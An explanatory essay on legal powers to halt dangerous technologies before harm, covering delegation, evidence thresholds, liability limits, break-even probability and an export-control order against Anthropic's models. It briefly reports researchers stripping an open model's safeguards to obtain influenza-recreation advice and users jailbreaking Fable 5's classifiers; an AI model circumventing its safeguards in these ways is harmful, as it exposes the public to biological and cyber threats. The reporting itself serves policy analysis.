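# Pre-emptive regulatory authority over catastrophic technological risks: hazard criteria, evidence thresholds and review

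## What pre-emptive regulatory authority is

Pre-emptive regulatory authority is a legal power to restrict or stop an activity before it has caused harm. A health inspector uses this kind of power when closing a restaurant kitchen because the freezer has failed, before anyone has fallen ill. The power matters most where the harm would be very large or permanent, because there may be no second chance to act. Environmental, chemical, financial and biosafety law all contain versions of it, and some AI bills from 2025 and 2026 would create one for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

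Pre-emptive regulatory authority is about the timing of regulation, and either a state or the federal government can hold it. In the United States, "preemption" usually refers instead to federal law overriding state law, a doctrine that determines which government's law applies. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law supersedes conflicting state law, whether Congress says so in the statute or only implies it.

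### Where the power comes from

A regulator has only the powers that a legislature gives it. In the United States, Congress passes a statute that gives an agency a task and leaves the details to the agency. The Congressional Research Service, in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), says technical expertise is perhaps the main reason for this arrangement, and notes that Congress can always amend the statute or repeal what the agency has done. Critics have long objected that the officials who write regulations answer less directly to voters than members of Congress do.

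The Constitution limits how much power Congress can delegate to an agency. In *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the "intelligible principle" test, which requires Congress to make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The challengers wanted a numerical cap on what the agency could collect for a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Court held that it was enough for Congress to tell the agency to collect what was "sufficient" for purposes Congress had defined. The test has been easy to pass. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), directives as broad as regulating in the "public interest" have survived it, and the Court used it to strike down statutes only in 1935. A pre-emptive statute therefore probably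 doesn't need a numerical trigger to be constitutional, but it does need to set boundaries on the agency's power.

An agency can exercise its power through rules or orders. A rule applies generally to future conduct, such as a limit on how much soot new cars may emit. An order decides a particular case, such as requiring one foundry to shut its furnace tonight. ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies agency procedure, describes rulemaking as essentially legislative and treats granting or refusing a licence as a decision in a particular case. The distinction is not exact, because the Act's definition of a rule also covers some measures of "particular applicability", such as setting one company's rates.

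The difference between rules and orders matters here mostly because of speed. To make an ordinary rule, an agency publishes a proposal, typically takes comments for at least 30 days, answers them, publishes the final text and then usually waits another 30 days before the rule takes effect. For a major rule, it must also weigh costs against benefits. As an exception, an agency can skip the comment stage when it would be impracticable or against the public interest. For most orders, by contrast, ACUS notes that the Act prescribes virtually no procedure. Any protection a firm has against a hasty order must therefore come largely from the statute that authorises the order.

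### Control after harm and control before it

Much of the law responds to harm after it has happened. A customer who slips on a wet shop floor sues the shop, a restaurant that served spoiled fish pays a fine, and a carmaker recalls a model whose brakes have failed on the road. Laws that aim to prevent harm are just as familiar. A learner needs a licence before driving alone, an electrician has to meet a wiring standard before anyone moves into the house, and a building inspector can order everyone off a scaffold that looks ready to fall.

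In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) class licensing and pre-release testing as preventive and incident reporting as responsive. They place liability in between, because damages compensate victims after a harm and the prospect of paying them makes firms careful beforehand. They favour prevention where a harm is irreversible or too fast for any remedy to arrive in time. However, prevention requires someone to predict the harm, and a rule based on predictions about a technology with thousands of uses can easily restrict harmless ones. Developers pay for prevention first and pass the cost to their customers, whereas under a responsive system victims bear the loss and then seek compensation, which may be slow and uncertain.

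Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that risk regulation typically does not compensate injured people, and that the form lawmakers usually apply to AI lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. Preventing an accident also removes the chance to learn from it. Kaminski also objects that such regulation tends to assume the technology will be used and tries only to fix it. A power to stop an activity outright does not rest on that assumption, which is part of why it needs more justification than a testing requirement does.

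### Findings, burdens of proof and courts

A finding is the regulator's formal written conclusion that the conditions in the statute hold. For example, if the statute allows an order against a plant that endangers public health, the agency has to state in writing that the plant does so, and on what evidence. This records the agency's reasons on the day it acted, so that a judge can check them.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A company that wants to sell a new drug carries this burden, so it gets no licence without convincing trials. A regulator that wants to stop something already under way normally carries the burden itself, so the firm can continue if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of proof is easily confused with the evidence threshold, which is how strong the evidence of danger must be before the regulator may lawfully act. A legislature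 can leave the burden on the regulator but set a low evidence threshold, by requiring the regulator to show only that a danger is plausible.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), federal judges examine whether an agency stayed within its statute, whether its decision was reasonable and adequately explained, and whether it followed the right procedure. They generally do not decide afresh whether a regulated plant is dangerous. The person suing needs a concrete stake in the dispute, and a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act generally has to wait until the agency's action is final. A court may also compel a step that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, so a regulator that fails to act on a warning can be taken to court too.

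### The chain of parts

Under a pre-emptive statute, the legislature first defines a hazard. When evidence of that hazard emerges, the regulator makes a finding and issues an order. The order expires unless someone renews it, and a court reviews what the regulator did.

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act, the main US statute on air pollution, allows the head of the Environmental Protection Agency to act "upon receipt of evidence" that a pollution source presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health or welfare, or to the environment. The normal course is to ask a federal court to restrain the polluter immediately. If a lawsuit could not protect people promptly enough, the agency head may issue an order directly, according to the text in OpenJurist's *42 USC 7603*. Before signing such an order, the agency head must therefore conclude both that the danger exists and that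 going to court first would take too long.

The order takes effect as soon as the agency issues it. According to FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 7603*, it lasts no more than 60 days unless the agency files suit within that period. Filing extends it by 14 days, or longer if the court agrees. The regulator can therefore act before going to court, but cannot keep the restriction in place for long without a judge's approval.

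The section does not quantify how strong the evidence must be. The threshold depends on the verbs, so small changes in wording can alter it. The Clean Air Act applies to a source that "is presenting" a danger, while the hazardous-waste provision in OpenJurist's *42 USC 6973* applies to waste that "may present" one.

### How the parts trade off

Suppose a legislature lowers the evidence threshold. The regulator will catch more real dangers, and will also stop more activities that were harmless all along. The cost of those mistakes is roughly:

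number of orders × share of them mistaken × length of each order × daily cost to the firm

A lower evidence threshold raises both the number of orders and the share that are mistaken. Drafters can limit the number of orders, the share of mistakes and the length of each order separately. As a hypothetical example, if an agency issues ten 60-day orders, half of them mistaken, and each costs $1 million a day, the mistaken orders waste $300 million. Capping orders at 14 days reduces the waste to $70 million. A narrow definition of the hazard reduces the number of orders because it covers fewer activities. Court review should reduce the share of mistakes, since an agency that expects a judge to read its reasons has some incentive to drop its weakest cases.

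This arithmetic is crude, because a two-week stop might put a small firm out of business but barely affect a large one. The formula also omits the disasters that a short order fails to prevent because it lapses before anyone has learned enough to renew it.

In *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Wansley builds a complete scheme on this bargain. He argues that an agency's power should vary with the information it has. To begin regulating, the agency would only have to show that a new technology plausibly creates a significant risk to health, safety or the environment. "Plausibly" means that the theory of harm is consistent with existing scientific evidence, even if no study has shown the harm. The possibility that fracking (breaking up rock with pressurised liquid to release oil and gas) contaminates groundwater would pass this test, but fears about fluoride in drinking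 water would fail because a large body of research contradicts them.

The agency could then organise randomised experiments with the technology and, where necessary, impose a moratorium on its use outside them. Because the threshold for acting is so low, both measures are temporary. When the experiments end, the agency must either start an ordinary rulemaking, with its usual evidence requirements, or lift the moratorium. Judges would review what Wansley calls the perimeter: whether the risk was plausible, how long the moratorium lasts, and how broadly it applies. They would not review the design of the experiments. Wansley considers "e-cigarettes" an acceptable target for a moratorium and "biotechnology" too vague. He thinks "nanotechnology" is a close call but would probably allow it. He keeps the courts involved because he expects agencies to be tempted to use moratoria to avoid the slow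 process of rulemaking.

The bargain carries over to catastrophic hazards, but the experiments may not. Wansley concedes that randomised trials might be neither feasible nor ethical for catastrophic risks, and without them a temporary ban lacks the evidence that was supposed to end it. A statute for such hazards needs another source of information while the order is in force, or each renewal will rest on the same thin evidence as the original order. That source might be testing under containment or compulsory disclosure by the firm.

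Constitutional law also gives drafters a reason to limit this power. A commentary on *Consumers' Research* in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that Justice Kavanaugh, concurring, and Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, both insisted that the more power Congress grants an agency, the less discretion it may leave the agency in using it. The power to halt an entire technology is large, so pairing it with tight definitions and short orders also helps protect the statute from constitutional challenge.

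### Late knowledge and early control

Scholars of emerging risk explain the appeal of a low threshold by a problem of timing. The historian of science David Collingridge gave the best-known account of it in 1980, and Parson restates it in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Early in a technology's life, regulators have the power to control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to choose the right controls, because those harms appear only as people build the technology, spread it and rearrange their lives around it. By the time the harms are clear, people with an interest in keeping the technology defend it, and regulators have lost much of their power to control it.

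Wansley adds that ordinary rulemaking demands a lot of information at the start, so an agency facing an uncertain new risk tends to wait. Meanwhile start-ups grow, form a trade association and hire lobbyists. People's habits also make a product harder to restrict, even without lobbying. Suppose mobile phones did cause cancer (there was no evidence that they did). In 1990 the United States had about five million wireless subscribers, and restricting the phones would probably have been politically possible. Today many people would object even if the industry didn't lobby. Wansley admits that he cannot prove the general claim and can only illustrate it, chiefly with fracking and e-cigarettes. He is also uneasy about cases like mobile phones. Acting before a lobby forms keeps options open, but acting before the public grows attached to a product lets officials shape what a later majority will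 want.

Parson thinks the record shows that regulation is not hopeless, because the dilemma does not hold everywhere. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways, as with pollutants from combustion, and controls catch up after a lag. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse in advance, but competent organisations run them using standardised designs or a limited number of sites, with layers of redundant safety measures, and hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle. The dilemma is serious when the mechanism of harm was previously unknown, as it was when chemists worked out in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. It is also serious when a technology is so loosely defined that lawmakers struggle to target it. Parson's examples include synthetic biology, climate engineering and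 artificial intelligence.

Parson writes that letting controls lag and then catch up counts as success only if no natural system collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. This condition is especially important for catastrophic hazards. Where waiting could cause serious harm, he thinks governments should impose controls before they know exactly which ones they want, and accept that some will prove too strict. The controls must then be easy to tighten, loosen or redesign as knowledge improves, and technically competent bodies would need more authority to revise them. He acknowledges that this would shift some power from elected institutions to experts, and that it raises awkward questions about how a regulated firm could contest the result.

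## The case for acting before harm and its limits

Anyone who wants regulators to act before harm occurs has to explain why making firms pay afterwards is not enough. Economists give three reasons. The harm may exceed what the firm could pay. It may be permanent, while knowledge about it is still growing. Or it may be so large that even a small chance of it outweighs everything else. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, which affect what kind of power a statute should create.

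### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Liability deters a firm less when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets, because it can't pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but any accident above $100 million would cost the utility the same. The utility may therefore build a plant that it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

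Suppose a utility has $100 million in assets, and an accident that would cost $5 billion has a 1% chance of happening. The total expected loss is $50 million, but the utility can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $1 million. A safety system that costs $10 million and halves the risk would prevent $25 million of expected harm but save the utility only $500,000, so the utility leaves it out.

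Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule than under strict liability, where a firm pays for an accident however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so it has a stronger incentive to be careful. That incentive is still too weak in the example, because the utility would have to spend $10 million to avoid an expected liability of $1 million.

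Firms in this position also have little reason to insure themselves. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of liability cover, and seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) concludes that the law therefore has to make insurance compulsory, and cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in environmental cases.

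Texas provided a good test in 2001, when it began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations of water-protection rules then fell noticeably among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the market. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the study it summarizes, found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The small drillers had apparently been counting on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage. Insurance premiums changed this without any official having to predict a spill or shut a well.

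So the judgment-proof problem supports compulsory insurance where insurers can price a loss and pay for it, and a power to stop the activity only where they cannot. Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage, and according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, probably no AI firm could cover a catastrophe of that size alone. A few of the largest technology companies might survive paying that much, but none would survive paying for a severe pandemic.

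Several writers have proposed extending liability further. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people or destroy at least $1 billion of property, among other triggers. That could work for catastrophes near the low end of the range of severity. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making all frontier AI firms jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

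In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil also proposes collecting the money before a catastrophe, through punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been uninsurable disasters. A firm could pay these damages, and they would give it a reason to reduce the larger danger too. Weil concedes that firms might learn to prevent the small, embarrassing accidents without doing much about the catastrophic ones. He would therefore tie the damages closely to how far preventing the small accidents also prevents the catastrophic ones. This condition is sensible, but to apply it a court would need to know a good deal about a disaster that has never happened.

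Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he finds that using both together is generally best. He also points out that a firm under safety rules still has too much incentive to take up a risky activity, because it does not pay for the expected harm that remains after it follows the rules. A stop order deals with the activity itself, but a mistaken one causes a much larger loss than a mistaken safety rule.

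### The break-even probability

Whether a restriction is worth its cost depends on how likely the disaster is. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if the regulator does nothing, *L* the loss, and *h* the share of the danger that the restriction removes. Without the restriction, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − *h*)*pL*, so the restriction prevents an expected loss of *phL*. If the restriction costs *C*, the two sides balance when

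*phL* = *C*, or *p\** = *C* / (*hL*)

*p\** is the break-even probability. Suppose a restriction costs $2 billion and would halve the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. Then *p\** is $2 billion divided by $500 billion, which is 0.4%, or 1 in 250. If the disaster is more likely than that, the restriction pays for itself on average.

| Assumption changed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
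| The restriction removes a tenth of the danger | 2% |
| The restriction costs $20 billion | 4% |
| The disaster would cost $10 trillion | 0.04% |

The value of *h* matters as much as *p* and *L*, although arguments about catastrophic risk usually focus on those two. It can be low if, for example, one country halts an activity and firms move it abroad. The restriction may then cost the full $2 billion and remove very little danger.

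The formula is practical because a regulator only needs to know whether the disaster is likelier than one in 250, not exactly how likely it is. However, the probability and the cost must cover the same period. Suppose a one-year halt costs the $2 billion and the danger is spread evenly over the year. A 60-day halt would then cost about a sixth as much but also prevent about a sixth as much harm, so shortening the order does not by itself make it easier to justify. The regulator has to justify a short order by what somebody can learn while it is in force.

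### The value of waiting

Two 1974 papers examined the value of learning more before making an irreversible choice. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development destroys the wilderness for good, whereas leaving it alone keeps both choices open. If better information will arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even to a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry showed that an analyst who replaces uncertain future returns with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

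A small example shows where the value comes from. Suppose a new product would bring society a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 5%. Launching it now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

That is a positive number, so an analyst who considered only launching or abandoning the product would launch it. Now suppose a test costs 1 and always finds the danger if there is one. A dangerous product then stays off the market, and the plan is worth

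0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

The chance that the product is dangerous is still 5%, so the extra 4 comes entirely from being able to change the decision after seeing the result.

Real tests miss some dangerous products. If the test catches a share *d* of them and raises no false alarms, the plan is worth 3.5 + 5*d*, which is better than launching now whenever *d* is above 0.2, or 20%. False alarms reduce the plan's value more than one might expect, because most products are safe. If the test wrongly condemns a share *f* of the safe products, the plan is better than launching now only when 5*d* − 9.5*f* is greater than 1. The false alarm rate must therefore stay below about 42% of safe products if the test catches every dangerous one, and below about 16% if it catches half.

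The size of the loss in this example depends on whether the harm can be reversed. If the company could recall the product at the first sign of trouble and hold the loss to 20, launching now would be worth 8.5, the same as testing. If the loss were smaller, launching and watching would be better. A company with assets of only 20 would be judgment-proof beyond that amount. It would lose 20 in a disaster however much everyone else lost, so it would gain nothing from a test worth 4 to society.

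Software can be very hard to recall. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment with a language model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removed its safeguards for about $200, after which it gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Getting instructions is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But Meta had released the model for anyone to download and could not take back the copies.

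The argument fails if nobody learns anything during the wait. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated assessment beforehand cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only when people use an AI system. Any laboratory test has a low *d* for such harms, and a small supervised release might reveal more than a long delay. In the example, even a perfect test is worth running only if its fees and society's losses during the wait total no more than 5.

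Stopping work on a technology can also be irreversible. A research team that disperses may never re-form, and a patient who dies during a delay can never benefit from the treatment. Keeping options open is therefore a much better reason for a short pause with a test attached than for an open-ended ban.

### Heavy tails

The example gave a dangerous product a single loss of 100, but real losses vary in size. Whether the largest ones dominate the expected loss depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a 1% chance each year, which adds $10 million to the expected annual loss. If losses ten times larger are a hundred times rarer, a $10 billion disaster adds $1 million and a $100 billion disaster adds $100,000, so an analyst can ignore anything much larger. If they are only five times rarer, the same two disasters add $20 million and $40 million, and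 the total keeps growing with each larger disaster the analyst includes.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that the worst cases tend to matter more than standard analysis assumes. He calls a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of events shrinks more slowly than exponentially as they become more extreme. Extreme events are too rare for experience to establish their probability, so the estimate depends on assumptions the analyst made before looking at any data. An analyst who acknowledges this has to leave substantial probability in the tail.

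Weitzman estimated that doubling greenhouse gases has about a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He based these figures, which he called "unbelievably crude", on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, plus an allowance for gases that warming itself releases. He then combined a fat-tailed probability distribution with a standard economic assumption that a loss hurts people more the poorer they already are, without any upper limit. His result, the Dismal Theorem, implies that society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more consumption in the worst case. He gets a usable answer by putting a finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on that value, which nobody can observe.

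Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that pain can be unlimited, which implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic, because societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be extremely expensive. He also shows that a fat tail produces an infinite loss only if it is very fat or people are extraordinarily averse to risk.

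Nordhaus also objected to Weitzman's climate figures. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of separate studies, and Nordhaus illustrates the mistake with a sample of 10 observations and another of 10,000. Combining the samples gives an estimate about as precise as the large sample alone, but averaging their upper limits gives a limit many times too high. Nordhaus then used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could hardly warm the planet by more than about 12°C. A firm upper limit on warming is enough to remove Weitzman's infinite result.

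Nordhaus also examined the severity of past economic collapses, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Although output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods he examined, he judged the tail too thin for the theorem to apply without more risk aversion than economists normally observe. This is the weakest part of his reply. His estimate of the tail is noticeably fatter for the very worst collapses, and the most extreme of those come from one country, Liberia. A collapsing country can also get food, loans and refuge from its neighbours, so a record of national disasters cannot show what happens when no neighbours are left to help.

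Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and he and Nordhaus disagree less than the name "Dismal Theorem" suggests. Nordhaus accepts that rare events can change the best policy a great deal without making it impossible to calculate. He imagines planners deciding how far from a fault line people may build. They start with the earthquake expected once a century, then consider rarer and rarer ones. Usually the safe distance levels off, but under the Dismal Theorem it grows from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and keeps growing without limit. Even when the distance does level off, a planner who considers only the once-a-century earthquake could get it badly wrong.

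Nordhaus's most useful point for regulators is that the theorem leaves out what policy can do. A possible loss, however large, should affect a decision only if the decision can change it. If no available measure could deflect the largest asteroids, for example, they should not affect the budget for asteroid defence. In the break-even formula, *h* may be close to zero where *L* is largest, so a regulator who relies on the worst case should have to explain how the order would prevent it.

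### Precaution and the risks it creates

Some lawyers would rather rely on the precautionary principle than on probabilities, but versions of the principle differ widely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies to AI a version which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone prevention when delay may have irreversible consequences. This version only removes an excuse for doing nothing. A Hawaii bill quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* would go much further, requiring regulation whenever an activity creates a substantial possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative, and making innovators prove that their products do no harm. The EU's courts apply a version with its own evidence requirements.

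The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is that restrictions create risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that approves medicines slowly leaves sick people untreated. Read literally, the principle forbids both the activity and stopping it. Sunstein thinks it seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

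The break-even formula can account for his objection. If a restriction creates a chance *r* of some other loss *M*, this increases the expected cost by *rM*, and *p\** becomes (*C* + *rM*) / (*hL*). In the earlier example, if the restriction also created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a different $1 trillion disaster, the break-even probability would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%. The restriction may still be worth having, but the case for it is weaker.

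Sunstein keeps a narrower rule, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Under it, when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and regulators cannot assign it a probability, they should lean towards the option whose worst result is least bad, an approach economists call maximin. Sunstein adds that regulators must still consider cost, prefer cheaper precautions that work as well, and check that the precaution would not itself risk causing a catastrophe.

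In the product example, the worst result of launching is a loss of 100, and the worst result of a perfect test is a wasted fee of 1. Under maximin, the test is therefore the better choice, whatever the 5% chance of danger. It would still be the better choice under maximin if that chance were one in a billion, even though the test would then be a waste of money. The rule is therefore sensible only where the probability really is unknown, so it matters a great deal who decides that it is unknown.

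### Trial and error, and the common law

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that the stronger form of precaution would make the world more dangerous. In a passage that Reason quotes from *Searching for Safety* (1988), he describes the demand for "trial without error". He argues that people can do nothing at all if they must first know how it will turn out. If trying new things becomes more expensive, people will try fewer of them, and existing hazards will go on killing people. Reason applies this argument to AI, which might speed up drug discovery, make driving safer and produce safer materials.

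Wildavsky is right that most safety comes from experience, but trial and error works only if someone survives the error and the loss is small enough to be justified by what is learned. In the product example, launching and watching is the better plan when a recall can hold the loss below 20. When the loss is 100, it outweighs the value of what is learned. His argument is therefore strongest against restrictions aimed at recoverable harms. It also counts against stopping a technology so completely that nobody can run the small trials that would show whether it is safe.

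Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends a different kind of gradual learning, by courts. He argues that the general law of injury, contract and crime can handle new technologies one case at a time, as it handled old ones. In his account, people greet an invention with wonder, then become frightened, then pass laws they would have been better off without, as they did with the printing press, comic books and lifts. He also argues that legislators cannot gather the detailed and changing information that good rules would need, that large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and that agencies leave outdated rules in place because rulemaking is so laborious. He accepts that the law should sometimes respond to a new technology, but wants such changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

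Existing law already offers some protection against harm from AI. According to Lawfare, developers owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their systems foreseeably put at risk, and may have to pay if their negligence causes physical harm. Arbel and colleagues argue, however, that legal doctrines built for existing technologies are badly suited to highly capable AI. Such systems can develop abilities that surprise even their makers, and nobody fully understands how they work internally. Arbel and colleagues want oversight to begin during research and development.

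The judgment-proof problem is, I would say, a stronger reply.

 

Courts learn mostly from cases in which somebody has already been harmed, and they discipline firms mainly by making them pay damages. Neither method works well for a harm that happens only once and that no firm could pay for. Dickinson's examples are also technologies, such as comic books, that could do only limited damage even if the law handled them badly. His warnings about captured and outdated rules still apply to a pre-emptive statute. An established company could encourage a regulator to halt a smaller rival's product, and a permanent ban could outlast the reasons for it. Both dangers are smaller if the statute defines hazards generally and orders made under it expire quickly.

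### What the arithmetic cannot settle

The break-even formula gives the probability of disaster needed to justify regulation, but someone still has to estimate the actual probability. John Maynard Keynes thought that for some questions, such as the prospect of a European war, there is no scientific basis for any probability. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King extend this to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and domination by robots, about which they think people can only tell stories. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) contrasts their view with Milton Friedman's, which is that people act as though they had assigned probabilities, whether or not they admit it. On Friedman's view, a commuter who takes the New York subway has in effect decided that an attack that day is very unlikely.

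Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman, because a regulator cannot avoid choosing. If the break-even probability is 0.4%, a regulator who lets a technology go ahead has acted as though the danger were less likely than that. This is a good reason to make regulators state their assumptions, but if one official assumes a 0.1% chance and another assumes 10%, it doesn't help determine which of them is right. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also acknowledge that scientists have no consensus on the probability of human extinction from AI. Where informed estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the formula shows what the disagreement is about but doesn't resolve it.

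Very large losses create a different problem, because they can justify a restriction even when the probability of harm is tiny. If the loss in the original example were $1 quadrillion instead of $1 trillion, the $2 billion restriction would break even at one chance in 250,000. If the loss included all the people who might ever live, almost any probability above zero would justify almost any restriction. The same reasoning can be used against restrictions, since someone can always suggest a tiny chance that the halted technology would have prevented some other catastrophe. Phillips-Robins still prefers cost-benefit analysis to the precautionary principle, which he considers too indeterminate to guide a decision. But he warns against relying on the numbers alone when they multiply a very low probability by a very large loss, and would require agencies to give a written argument alongside them.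 An agency would then have to explain how the disaster could happen, which is harder than assuming a larger loss.

The benefits lost by delay may be the hardest quantity to estimate. Unlike the victims of a disaster, the patients whom a halted technology would have cured can't be identified. Suppose the technology in the example would have saved 20,000 lives during a one-year halt, and the regulator values each life at $10 million. The cost of the halt rises from $2 billion to $202 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 0.4% to about 40%. If the disaster would kill ten million people, the loss at the same value per life is $100 trillion, and the break-even probability falls back to about 0.4%. A regulator would have to choose between these break-even probabilities before the technology had saved or killed anyone.

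## Stopping a technology with powers written for other purposes

When no statute lets a regulator stop a dangerous technology, officials who want it stopped have to find an existing law that seems to cover it. Legislators wrote that law for a different danger, so its tests and limits may have little to do with the new danger. In 2014, the White House paused a kind of virus research by withholding grants. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to halt two AI models three days after their release.

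### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic, a leading US developer of frontier models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems) that blocked requests resembling hacking attempts.

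Two days later, the chief executive of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, told the White House that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a POLITICO story that relies mostly on unnamed officials, reports that senior officials met on the morning of June 12 and then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company received an order at 5:21 that afternoon.

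A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

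### Whether export law reached the models

The letter cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in a regulation, allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. The department imposes this requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials had fairly regularly sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, but had never sent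 one this broad.

Export law covers sending a technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. That description fits a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, never the weights. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not count remote use of cloud software as an export. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

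The department could have replied in at least two ways. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for, say, a cyberattack tool. Officials could also argue that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the distillation argument. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

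Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But his theory about dangerous answers would most naturally justify blocking those answers. Justifying a ban on all foreign use also requires the claim that Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about that.

### The danger and the evidence for it

The letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters story by Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. It gave no details. In their calls with the company, officials talked about the jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak works equally well regardless of the user's nationality, so a rule based on nationality was poorly suited to this danger.

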